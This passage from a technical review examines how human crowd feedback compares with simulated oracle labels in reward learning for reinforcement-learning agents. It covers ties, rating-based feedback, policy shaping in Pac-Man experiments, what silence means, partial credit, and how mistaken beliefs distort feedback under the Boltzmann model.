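Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to ties, which makes sense given how a reward model learns. Training pulls the model's predicted total rewards for two clips together when the crowd calls them equal, and pushes them apart when the oracle prefers one, however small the real difference. Early in training most clips show aimless movement, so an oracle that never declares a tie teaches the model to treat many trivial differences as important.

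Lee and colleagues' simulated teachers give this explanation some support. On a four-legged walker, a teacher that declared ties between close pairs produced a better agent than the perfect oracle did. But Metcalf and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, which they could have done by letting their oracle declare ties when the totals were close and checking whether the crowd's lead disappeared. People may instead have preferred clips that showed some progress, as they did in Enduro, or a better posture, as they did with Ant.

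If disagreement between annotators is mostly noise, an agent should learn more from the pairs on which people agree. After the first round, the researchers dropped the pairs that most people could not judge and ranked the remaining 173 by how much people agreed. To test the effect of agreement, they then trained agents on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, on 100 random pairs, and on the 100 with the least.

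| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the most agreement reduced performance on two tasks, and the small gain on the running task was within the normal variation between runs. This is possibly because a reward model needs close comparisons as well as clear ones. Keeping only the clear ones removes the examples that show which differences are small, and probably also makes the clips less varied.

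The test was limited because only about 30 pairs in the first round reached even moderate agreement, so people were still divided on most of the 100 "most agreed" pairs. There were only 173 pairs to choose from, so 27 were in both the top and bottom groups. Metcalf and colleagues did not repeat the test in later rounds, when people agreed far more often and the filter would have had more agreed pairs to select.

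A tie also doesn't show whether both clips were good or both were bad. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by asking for a separate rating of each clip, for example "bad", "neutral" or "good". Its reward model sets the boundaries between ratings based on how often the person uses each one. If someone rates 20 clips out of 100 as bad, 50 as neutral and 30 as good, the model sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted reward and puts one boundary between the 20th and 21st clips and the other between the 70th and 71st. A generous person's "good" can therefore cover more clips than a strict person's.

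An oracle for ratings is harder to define than one for comparisons. The reward function gives a total for each clip but doesn't set a boundary between neutral and good, so White and colleagues divided the possible range of totals into equal parts. With this oracle, ratings on five or six levels trained a simulated walker better than comparisons did. On a four-legged robot, two or three levels worked better than comparisons, but adding more levels made the agent worse. White and colleagues suspect that the way they set the boundaries caused this. If so, even an errorless oracle can give misleading results when researchers must invent part of its standard. White and colleagues also report that ratings can outperform comparisons with real people, who found rating clips less demanding and less frustrating than comparing them.

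### Why the crowd fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues say the gap late in training arises because, as the agent improves, both clips in a pair look nearly right and people can no longer see which is better. The oracle can still rank them because it compares exact reward totals.

If this were the main cause, people should have agreed with each other less, declared more ties and matched the oracle less often as training went on. But Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Metcalf and colleagues take the rise as a sign that choosing became easier, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it became harder.

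Whether the other two predictions hold depends on the task. On walking, the match rate fell in the last two rounds and ties were still about as common as preferences at the end, so the explanation fits reasonably well. On running, ties were also still common, but the match rate rose slightly. On standing, preferences steadily replaced ties, people agreed with each other more and more, and the match rate rose slightly too. Yet the crowd's agent fell furthest behind the oracle's on standing. After the last round, it improved only from 0.59 to 0.61, while the oracle's agent went from 0.60 to 0.96.

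The results for standing would be better explained if people shared a standard that differs from the reward function's. For example, most people might accept a posture as good standing when the reward function still gives it a low score, and so teach the agent to stop improving there. This would be a systematic error relative to the oracle, and asking more people would not remove it.

The finished agents' behaviour hints that something like this can happen. In an example of what the crowd taught as walking, both of the robot's feet leave the ground at once, which makes it a run. In the running example, it is hard to tell whether they ever do, and Metcalf and colleagues note that the two behaviours may have been swapped. People who judge from short clips whether a gait looks right may well miss this distinction. This is only a hint, because the researchers did not ask participants what they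 were looking for.

### Trained crowds and recorded behaviour

The participants in the Apple study had only a description of the task, whereas the workers in *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) received written rules for judging the clips and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers hired about 100 people aged 18 to 45 with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. They also mixed in pairs that experts had already labelled and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold. On a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction, the examples and the filter each raised accuracy, and with both, the workers agreed with the experts 98 per cent of the time. The experts applied the same rules as the workers, so this figure doesn't show how often either group would match the reward function.

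The agents in this study learned from recordings and did no practice of their own. Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 labelled pairs per task, fitted a reward model to them, used it to score a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and trained an agent on the scored recordings. They compared crowd labels with those of a total-reward oracle and with the reward function itself. On nine sets of recordings of walking, hopping and running robots, where 0 is a random agent and 100 an expert, the average scores were:

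| Learning method | Reward model | Reward function | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple network | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Simple network | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 78.3 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Simple network | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

IQL, CQL and TD3BC are standard methods for learning from recordings. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can weight some moments of a clip more than others, while the simple network adds them all up with equal weight.

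In four of the six rows, the crowd and the oracle are less than four points apart. With TD3BC, the crowd scores 23 points lower than the oracle in one row and 8 points higher in the other, although both rows use the same labels. The differences on individual datasets are even larger than these averages show. On one set of hopping recordings, IQL scored 87.1 with the crowd's labels and a simple network, and 22.7 with the same labels and a transformer. Each figure averages only three runs, so some of this is chance, but the choice of network often mattered more than whether the labels came from people.

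Learning from recordings can also hide differences between labels. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that if the recordings show only expert behaviour, these methods largely ignore the reward and copy the behaviour. Some of the recordings in the table include some expert behaviour, so similar scores on those are weaker evidence about the labels than similar scores from an agent that had to practise.

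In all five Atari games, agents trained on crowd labels scored higher than agents trained on oracle labels. The difference was well within the variation between runs in every game except Breakout (33.5 with crowd labels, 3.0 with oracle labels) and Q*bert (about 11,300 and 8,200). Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple sum of points leaves out. In Breakout, for instance, two-second clips may contain no points, so the oracle labels them a tie even when a person can see that the paddle is about to miss the ball.

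The Q*bert result is the opposite of the one from 2017, when the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected the short clips were confusing. The later study's clips were about as short, but the workers had to play the game for at least ten minutes first, and the recordings came from an agent well into its training. Either change may have helped, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell which did.

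### Rules that differ from the reward function

The crowd's largest lead in driving came on the left turn, where the crowd-trained agent succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, compared with 52 per cent for the agent trained on oracle labels and 53 per cent for the one trained on the reward function. The written rules probably contributed more to this lead than any special insight from the workers.

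The reward function for driving gives one point per metre travelled and takes off 0.3 points for each tenth of a second and 40 for a collision, along with some smaller terms. Suppose the car covers 50 metres in one five-second clip and crashes at the end, and in another five-second clip it waits behind a stationary car. The first clip scores about 50 − 15 − 40 = −5 and the second about −15, so a total-reward oracle prefers the crash. The workers' rules put avoiding a collision ahead of speed, so they should prefer the clip where the car waits. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the agent trained on the reward function hits the car in front, while the one trained on the crowd's feedback stops and then drives on safely.

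The rules for judging the robots also differed from the reward function. Workers had to prefer a robot that walked steadily to one that was about to fall, even if the second had travelled further. A worker who followed this rule perfectly would sometimes disagree with an oracle that adds up rewards. Those disagreements should not count as human error, because the researchers had given the workers and the oracle different goals. The same mismatch occurred earlier with Ant, where the contractors had instructions to prefer an upright robot.

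This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a crowd that does better than an oracle may have better judgement or may be following better instructions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could write a program that applies the workers' rules and train another agent on its labels.

### Choosing between methods

Developers mostly use oracles to choose between learning methods. For that purpose, it doesn't matter if people's labels produce somewhat worse agents, as long as the best method with an oracle is also the best with people. Metcalf and colleagues say their results justify using oracles to develop methods and test their components. But they tried only one learning method, so their data can't show whether methods would rank the same with people as with an oracle.

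The results from recorded behaviour suggest that a developer who tests only with oracle labels may choose the wrong network for crowd labels. With TD3BC, the simple network beat the transformer by 11 points when trained on oracle labels, but the transformer won by 20 with crowd labels. This reversal is not a general rule, since with IQL and CQL the two networks ranked in the same order for both kinds of label.

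In a more recent test, Zhou and Biyik study active learning, in which a program selects the pairs likely to be most informative instead of random ones. Their method, PreferenceEKF, estimates how uncertain the reward model is and updates that estimate after each answer. They developed it with a simulated teacher that chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and gave the wrong answer on roughly 5 to 15 per cent of pairs. With this teacher, three of the four rival methods learned significantly faster with active learning than with random pairs. PreferenceEKF was already fast with random pairs and gained little from active learning.

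They then ran all five methods on crowd labels that Yuan and colleagues had collected. None of the methods predicted the crowd's other labels well, and none did better with pairs it chose than with random ones. With simulated labels, choosing pairs had clearly helped three of the methods.

Zhou and Biyik think the cause is that the labels came from many people with different preferences, while their methods assume a single person. That may be part of the reason, but these workers had shared written rules and had passed a check against expert labels, which should have made their labels more alike than those of most crowds. The rules themselves may also have contributed, because a reward model that adds up a score for each moment cannot easily represent a rule such as "a robot that nearly falls is worse, however far it gets".

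Yuan and colleagues found that active learning helped when the labels came from a crowd. They collected 100 new labels on pairs about which several reward models disagreed and 100 on random pairs, then trained agents on each set. In a maze task, the agent scored 64.4 with the first set and 47.0 with random pairs. With a hopping robot, the scores were 63.3 and 42.8.

The two findings may be compatible, because Yuan and colleagues measured how well the agent did, while Zhou and Biyik measured how well the reward model predicted labels. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments with simulated labels, some reward models predicted the teacher's choices much better than others, yet the agents trained on them did about equally well. A reward model that predicts a crowd's labels poorly might therefore still produce an agent that does well, but Zhou and Biyik did not report training any agents on the crowd's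 labels.

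## Several right answers, leniency and silence

A person who disagrees with an oracle may be right, because many tasks have several good solutions and some oracles accept only one. People also leave many actions unjudged, and a researcher who misinterprets their silence can count a sound judgement as a mistake.

### One accepted move or several

As an example, an agent has to get from the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid to the top right, with a wall in the middle square. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. It can go up the left side and along the top, or along the bottom and up the right side. Either route takes four steps and earns 6 points.

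A strict oracle approves a move only if its own policy would make the same move. Suppose its policy goes up first, but an agent starts a flawless four-step run by going right. The oracle rejects the first step and approves the other three, because from the next square onwards the quickest way is to keep going. A person who praises all four steps therefore has a match rate of 75 per cent.

A tolerant oracle approves any move that is nearly as good as the best one. Write Q(s, a) for the points the agent can still earn if it makes move a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. The oracle approves a if

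Q(s, a) ≥ max Q(s, b) − δ

where the maximum runs over every move b available in s, and δ is the tolerance margin. On the grid, the verdicts are:

| Square | Move | Points still to come | Strict | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Up | 6 | good | good | good | good |
| Start | Right | 6 | bad | good | good | good |
| Start | Into the edge | 5 | bad | bad | good | good |
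| Bottom middle | Right | 7 | good | good | good | good |
| Bottom middle | Into a wall | 6 | bad | bad | good | good |
| Bottom middle | Back left | 5 | bad | bad | bad | good |

With a margin of zero, only the two routes earn praise. Wider margins also allow wasted steps, which add up. With a margin of 2, the agent can step back and forth between these two squares forever and earn praise every time. Such loops may partly explain why lenient oracles did so much damage in the simulation by Huang and colleagues. A margin is easier to choose in Pac-Man, because the agent loses 1 point for a wasted step and 500 for being captured. A margin of 3 therefore allows a short detour but never a fatal move.

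*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* avoids the cut-off. Its appendix describes an oracle that rates a clip by its optimality gap, which is how far the behaviour falls short of what an expert agent could have achieved. Both routes on the grid have a gap of zero. The values come from trained agents, so they contain errors, which the paper argues are compatible with the noise in human labels. That is doubtful as a general claim, because a trained agent's estimates tend to be worst in situations it has rarely visited, and people have no particular reason to make mistakes in the same situations.

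Strict oracles are simpler to build and remained in use. Krening and Feigh built one from a list of advised moves to simulate praise and blame. It praised the agent for making the advised move and blamed it for any other.

### How policy shaping uses a verdict

The best-known test of a strict oracle against people used policy shaping, the method that treats praise as a claim that a move is right. For each move in each situation, the learner counts the praise, subtracts the blame and calls the result Δ. If C is the assumed accuracy of the teacher, the probability that the move is good is

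P(good) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.7 and three net approvals, the probability is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or 0.93. Five approvals and two objections give the same result, because only the difference counts. With no feedback, or with equal numbers of approvals and objections, the probability stays at 0.5.

The learner then multiplies this probability by how strongly its own experience favours the move, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose a new agent stands at the start of the grid with no experience, and a strict oracle has praised "up" once and mistakenly blamed "right", a perfect move, once. The probabilities are 0.7 for up, 0.3 for right and 0.5 for each of the two useless moves into the edge. After rescaling, the agent goes up 35 per cent of the time and into each edge 25 per cent, but the mistaken blame means it goes right only 15 per cent of the time.

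Bad feedback of this kind slows the agent's learning but doesn't stop it, because experience can correct its effects. In the experiment by Cederborg and colleagues, an estimated advantage of 10 points, the value of one food pellet, multiplied a move's odds by nearly 800, while a single objection cut them by only 40 per cent.

The formula scores each move separately, so several moves can be good at once. Griffith and colleagues derived it but then used a variant that assumes only one move is right, in which praise for one move counts against all the others. If "up" has three net approvals and no other move has any, the variant sends an inexperienced agent up 81 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent under the formula. The variant learns faster when only one move is right. On the grid, it would steer the agent away from a good route just because nobody had given feedback on it.

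Griffith and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner has the wrong value of C. Their simulated teacher responded half the time and was right 80 per cent of the time. When the learner assumed 55 per cent, it gained almost nothing from the feedback. When it assumed 100 per cent, it learned faster than with the true value, though they warn that overestimating C can produce a poor policy if feedback is scarce. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates C for each simulated teacher instead of fixing it. Such an estimate still depends on the standard used to judge the feedback. A person who approves of both routes looks less accurate than they are when compared with a strict oracle.

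### Twenty-six people and one winning policy

Cederborg and colleagues expected people to give useful feedback that was somewhat worse than an oracle's. To make the comparison fair, they had 26 volunteers and the oracle judge the same moves. The researchers played Pac-Man on two boards, winning some games and losing others, and recorded a five-minute video of each. Pac-Man paused after every move, and the volunteers pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". The oracle judged each move against its one winning policy.

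The researchers then trained agents on each set of verdicts in runs of 1,000 games. They compared the agents by their average score over a run, which is higher when an agent learns sooner. Final scores would have shown little difference, because every agent eventually learned to play these boards well.

| Teacher | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

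The oracle's feedback added 18 points on each board. People's feedback added 36 on one and 59 on the other.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain this lead. The published margins of error for the human scores, about 1 and 4 points, are too small because they were calculated as if the 780 training runs were independent, when the verdicts came from only 26 people. But even if all the variation between runs came from differences between teachers, the margins would be about 6 and 23 points, which are still smaller than the leads over the oracle of 18 and 41 points.

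Cederborg and colleagues' explanation is that people recognised many ways of winning, while the oracle recognised only one. The oracle was still right in the most dangerous situations, where only one move escapes the ghost, so its feedback was better than none. The oracle's policy always won, but not necessarily in the fewest steps, and some of the moves the oracle marked as wrong may have been better than the policy's own.

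This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. It could have done so by having a tolerant oracle, one that accepted other routes, judge the same videos. If that oracle's feedback had worked as well as people's, accepting other routes would explain people's whole lead. The study's oracle also gave no feedback on moves it had not encountered while learning, so people may simply have given more feedback. The paper does not report how often this happened.

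People may instead have done well because they praised a lot. The recorded moves were much better than random ones, so an agent gains from repeating them whether or not they were the best available. Cederborg and colleagues tried a teacher that praised every move and one that blamed every move, and constant praise worked significantly better. They do not give the score for constant praise. If it was close to 462 and 413, the volunteers' judgement would have added little beyond their readiness to praise.

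*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, cites the experiment as validation of policy shaping on human trainers. The experiment supports this in that an agent with human feedback beat an agent without a teacher, but it did not compare policy shaping with any other way of using people's feedback. It also did not report a match rate, so the volunteers may have agreed with the oracle on most moves or on barely half. It shows how useful their verdicts were to one learner on two small boards, with one oracle that recognised a single policy. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended the method to much larger problems in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, but tested it in simulation.

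### When accepting every route slows learning

The follow-up *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) gives some reason to doubt that tolerance alone explains the result. The researchers point out that people might have done well by steering the agent towards whichever winning route was easiest to learn. They built two grids, each with two equally short routes. The routes were mirror images in one grid, while in the other, one route ran alongside pits.

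Ten graduate students gave feedback to an agent on both grids. None preferred one mirror image over the other. On the grid with pits, six preferred the safer route and four had no preference, one of whom wanted the agent to know more than one path. Both routes earn the same if the agent never missteps, so a tolerant oracle with a margin of zero approves both. But an agent that is still exploring will sometimes step sideways into a pit, so the six had a good reason for their preference. People can reasonably be stricter than an oracle as well as more lenient. However, the students stated these preferences in interviews afterward, and the study does not compare them with the buttons they pressed.

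Sahni and colleagues then used simulated teachers to see which habit helps an agent most. On the grid with pits, praising only the safe route worked best. Praising only the risky route came second, and the agent's average reward was no longer measurably below the best possible after about 109 games. When the teacher praised both routes, this took about 177 games, probably because an agent with one approved route has less to explore. The result reversed in a larger version of the mirror-image grid, where wide corridors created many shortest routes. There, the agent learned most slowly from a teacher that praised a single path and ignored everything else.

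So a strict oracle can teach faster than a tolerant one, which seems to conflict with the Pac-Man result. The difference may come from how the feedback reached the agent. The simulated teachers on the grids could praise their chosen route whenever the agent happened to take it, while the feedback in the Pac-Man study covered only the moves in the videos. If the recorded player had taken a different good route from the oracle's, the oracle would have marked that route as wrong without ever being able to praise its own. A strict oracle is probably least harmful when the agent can find the route the oracle approves of.

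### What silence means

The volunteers in the Pac-Man study gave no feedback about 30 per cent of the time. A learner can ignore this silence, as policy shaping normally does, or treat it as weak praise or weak blame. Cederborg and colleagues tried to settle the question by telling people what silence would mean. After the open-ended sessions, they gave each half of the volunteers a different set of new instructions and showed everyone the same videos, mirrored so that the volunteers would not recognise them.

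| What silence would mean | When to press "correct" | When to press "bad" | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Correct action | Bad action | 462 | 413 |
| No mistake | Only if sure the move was best | Whenever the move could have been better | 447 | 371 |
| Could have done better | When the move was reasonably good | Only if sure of a serious mistake | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant approval lowered the scores almost exactly to the oracle's 444 and 372. Telling them that it meant disapproval made hardly any difference. But the volunteers who heard that silence meant "no mistake" were also told to praise only moves they were sure were best and to criticize any move that fell short, which is close to the standard of a strict oracle. The drop in their scores somewhat supports the idea that the open-ended feedback was useful because people praised generously.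 It could equally come from the information lost when people stopped praising ordinary good moves.

The researchers also kept the open-ended verdicts the same and changed only how the learner interpreted silence. Counting silence as praise improved learning on both boards. It worked better even for volunteers who had been told that silence would count as disapproval. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show people mean silence as praise. Praising the unjudged moves helped because most of the recorded moves were worth repeating, which is also why praising all of them helped.

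Other experiments suggest that silence more often means disapproval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to train a cartoon dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the screen, and the dog ran to one of the four sides. Only one side was right each time, so no other move could count as good. The researchers sorted training sessions by whether people responded to more than half of the right moves and whether they responded to more than half of the wrong ones. The counts for paid workers combine the studies in which the agent could look like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

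| Strategy | Usual response to right moves | Usual response to wrong moves | Sessions, volunteers | Sessions, paid online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Praise | Blame | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Blame | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

The two groups differ partly because of who was in them. Some of the volunteers came from internet communities for dog trainers, who often rely on treats and avoid punishment. In one of the two volunteer studies, people with more experience of dog training were more likely to be reward-focused. The online workers earned a bonus if the dog reached 90 per cent accuracy, which gave them a reason to respond to everything. The researchers also left out workers' sessions in which accuracy stayed below 50 per cent. The agent's appearance made no significant difference.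 Very few people in either group used silence as approval.

Loftin and colleagues turn these strategies into a formula. The teacher misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent after a move that seems right with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. Then

P(silence | right move) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong move) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A reward-focused teacher with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and an error rate of 0.085 is silent after 17 per cent of right moves and 83 per cent of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, a move followed by silence is 83 per cent likely to be wrong, so silence is almost as informative as a button press. When a teacher is balanced, with μ₊ equal to μ₋, silence carries no information.

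The same arithmetic helps to reconcile the dog experiment with the Pac-Man one. Suppose the teacher behaves as before but the agent is right nine times in ten. Right moves are now so much more common than wrong ones that 65 per cent of silences follow right moves. Counting silence as praise can therefore work on recordings of competent play, even when the teacher uses silence to disapprove, but it would mislead an agent that is just starting out and gets most moves wrong.

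A learner can also infer the teacher's strategy. Once it has enough praise and blame to be confident about some positions of the rat, it can check whether the teacher tended to stay silent after right or wrong moves there, and interpret silences elsewhere the same way. Loftin and colleagues compared such a learner with one that ignored silence. Both reached 75 per cent accuracy at about the same speed, but the one that inferred the strategy needed significantly fewer steps to get every position right. Only 26 people finished training an agent in that study, and most of the sessions were reward-focused, which is where the method can help most.

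People can change strategy within a session. *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), an earlier report of the same studies, describes 64 sessions from the first group of volunteers that began reward-focused. Ten of them ended balanced, often when the dog was already doing well. Loftin and colleagues suggest that once most moves were right, people began to punish the few wrong ones.

People may also fall silent because the agent has stopped improving. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) proposes that feedback follows a move's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it is than what the agent currently tends to do. A good move earns praise while it is new, but once the agent makes it every time, its advantage is zero and the teacher gives no feedback. Compared with an oracle that praises every right move, the teacher would appear to omit more and more feedback.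 Knox and Stone (2012) tested a way to restore feedback by having the agent deliberately choose moves it rated as worse when its trainer had become quieter. Loftin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that mistakes can raise the rate of feedback, which would mean that teachers are sometimes quiet because they are satisfied.

The dog experiment also gives a rare measure of how accurate lay people are when a task has exactly one right answer. Counting only the moves that people judged, the average error rate was 8.5 per cent among the volunteers and 3.4 per cent in the first study of online workers, so they matched a perfect oracle about 91 and 97 per cent of the time. One participant described hitting the wrong buttons at first, so some of the errors were slips of the hand. On a task this simple, lay people's accuracy is close to an oracle's and well above the 70 per cent that Cederborg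 and colleagues assumed. These figures don't show how people would do on tasks where the right move is hard to see.

### Praise for what comes next

An oracle's praise refers to the action the agent has just taken, but people sometimes praise an action they are hoping for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one, and could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The researchers told them that these messages were feedback and that they could not give Sophie orders.

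Many people gave orders anyway. Fifteen of the 18 sent positive messages about an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf in front of Sophie. No step of the recipe calls for leaving an empty bowl on the shelf, so the praise only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. For eight people, fewer than half of the messages about objects were about the one Sophie had last used.

The learning program could not recognise a hint, so it credited the praise to whatever had just happened. If Sophie had just turned to the shelf, she became more likely to do so again, which was harmless. If she had just put the flour down in the wrong place, the same click rewarded that mistake. An oracle comparison would mark the person as wrong in the second case, although the person knew what should happen next. Researchers can reduce the problem through task design. In the Pac-Man study, the agent stood still after each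 move, and the researchers told participants to give their evaluation then.

About 70 per cent of the rewards were positive, a stronger lean towards praise than Huang and colleagues measured with their robot arm. Most participants already leaned this way in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were encouraging her as they would a human pupil, or that they thought she ignored criticism because she didn't react to it. In either case, some of the praise was not a judgement of her actions, and it would appear as leniency in a match rate. All but one of the participants still taught her the task.

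### Partial credit

People who agree on what counts as success can still disagree about failure. In the study of the card game Set, nearly everyone recognised a correct selection, but the models trained on different people's scoring rules ranged from almost useless to perfect.

The scoring rules show why agreement on the right answer was not enough. Georgiou and colleagues fitted each person's marks with

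mark = k + u·c + v·f

where c is the number of chosen cards that belong to the solution, from 0 to 3, and f is the number of card features that satisfy the rules of the game, from 0 to 4. The weights u and v describe how the person gives credit. Suppose the robot picks two of the right cards, but only one feature satisfies the rules. Someone who counts cards gives a fairly high mark, while someone who counts features gives a low one. An oracle that used either person's rule would count the other person as inaccurate.

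The correct selection has c = 3 and f = 4, and no wrong selection reaches either number. Any rule that gives credit for cards, for features or for both therefore gives the correct selection the highest mark. A model that exactly reproduced the marks from any of these rules would solve every board, so the large differences in success must come from how easily the model could learn each pattern of partial credit from limited examples. Credit for features may be easier to learn because it depends only on the three chosen cards, while credit for cards requires the model to work out where the solution lies on the rest of the board. Georgiou and colleagues do not say which pattern worked best, so this is a guess.

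The formulas fitted people's marks well, explaining 84 per cent of the variation on average. But the models learned from marks that the formulas generated, which lacked a real teacher's slips and changes of mind. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the scoring rule. A model trained directly on people's marks would also be affected by these inconsistencies.

It is hard to predict who will use a helpful rule. Familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference in this study, but only 12 of the 36 participants were familiar with it, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. When 46 passers-by rated simulated robots, Fang and colleagues found that the ratings were fairly correlated with people's characteristics, most of all with their education and experience with robots, and less with their teaching experience and trust in robots. A developer who recruits from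 a different group may therefore get a different standard of partial credit, even for a task on which everyone recognises success.

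## Mistaken beliefs about the task or the agent

A person can want exactly what the reward function rewards and still give different feedback from the oracle, because feedback also depends on what the person expects to happen. Someone who thinks a safe path is dangerous will steer an agent away from it, and someone who thinks a clumsy robot is skilful will steer it towards manoeuvres it can't manage. Both errors are systematic because they recur whenever the same situation does.

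### A safe shortcut

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, give the example of people who avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous. Suppose an agent has to cross a grid with holes in it to fetch a cookie. With their experiment's point values, the agent gains 10 points for the cookie, loses 1 for each step and loses 100 for falling into a hole. A shortcut takes five steps and passes three tiles that border a hole, while a detour takes nine steps and stays clear of the holes. The ground is firm, so the shortcut scores 5 points and the detour scores 1.

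The person giving feedback wants the agent to fetch the cookie quickly without falling. But she thinks that the ground is icy and that the agent has a one in three chance of sliding into a hole from each edge tile. If she were right, the shortcut would end in a fall 70 per cent of the time and be worth about −70 points on average. So she picks the detour, which is sensible given what she believes.

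If the learner assumes she knows the ground is firm, it can account for the 4 points she gave up by changing its estimate of what she wants. The table shows three candidate reward functions and the probability that someone with each one would pick the detour, calculated using the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1.

| Candidate reward function | Shortcut | Detour | Chance of picking the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
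| Intended: each step costs 1 | 5 | 1 | 2% |
| Dislikes edges: each edge tile costs 3 more | −4 | 1 | 99% |
| Likes walking: each step earns 1 | 15 | 19 | 98% |

If the three candidates start out equally likely, this one choice lowers the probability of the intended reward function to about 1 per cent. The learner can't determine whether she dislikes edges or likes walking. An agent trained on the second reward function would needlessly avoid edges on firm ground, and one trained on the third would needlessly take the long way round even on a map with no holes.

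### One parameter for every kind of error

The Bradley-Terry formula is the two-option case of the Boltzmann model, the standard description of a teacher who is roughly but not perfectly rational. If a person chooses from a set of options, and R(c) is the total reward of the behaviour that option c represents, then

P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. For the off switch, the options can be all the moments at which the person could have pressed it. Jeon and colleagues derive the model from a person who settles for an option that falls short of the best by some average amount. The larger the shortfall, the lower β is.

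This single parameter has to account for every way in which a person departs from the best choice. It can make the person more or less consistent, but as long as β is above zero, the option with the most reward is the most likely one. No value of β therefore describes a person who reliably picks the worse option for a good reason. Suppose the woman in the example sees 20 such pairs and picks the detour every time. If the learner keeps the intended reward function, the best it can do is set β to zero, which treats each of her choices as a coin toss. It must then ignore all her other feedback, including good judgements about routes far from any hole. Otherwise it has to change the reward function.

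A low β limits the damage from each error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the learner's assumed β rises. In the example, one detour makes "dislikes edges" 55 times as likely as the intended reward function with β = 1, but only about 1.6 times as likely with β = 0.1. But the person repeats the error, so a learner with a low β still reaches the same wrong conclusion, though more slowly. After ten detours with β = 0.1, the ratio is about 80 to 1.

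Ghosal and colleagues nevertheless report that fitting β to people's own feedback improves what a learner infers, even when the people have systematic biases. They gave each person, real or simulated, four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and found the β that best explained that feedback. Their result is compatible with the argument above, because a fitted β helps mainly by keeping the learner from giving poor feedback too much weight. Their learner also inferred each new reward function from only five pieces of feedback, so a repeated error had little time to build up.

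*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm done by a person's errors with the harm done by misinterpreting them. One simulated person is short-sighted and heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies too many steps away to notice. A learner using the Boltzmann model infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. Across the paper's tests, using this model for every kind of person did far more harm than the irrationality itself did when the learner modeled it correctly. But the learner assumed β = 10, which made it treat every choice as strong evidence of what the person wanted, and a lower value would probably have narrowed the difference.

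*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if the Boltzmann model can't explain what people do when the reward is known, a learner can't use it to recover the correct reward from their behaviour.

One remedy is to replace R(c) with the reward the person expects, given their beliefs. With the icy ground included, the shortcut has an expected reward of −70 and the detour 1, so the woman's choice fits the intended reward function almost perfectly. But the learner must now infer both her beliefs and the reward function, and a fear of ice explains her choices just as well as a dislike of edges does. Shaheen and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that feedback alone often can't distinguish such explanations.

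### The trial with the icy ground

Most earlier research had assumed that beliefs about the world affect feedback in tasks with a sequence of moves. Shaheen and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 211 participants, who helped plan routes for a game character. The trial used 20 maps, each a 6-by-12 grid of tiles with 12 to 25 holes. For each map, the researchers computed the best policy for stable ground and the best policy for slippery ground, where the character had a one in three chance of slipping on any tile next to a hole.

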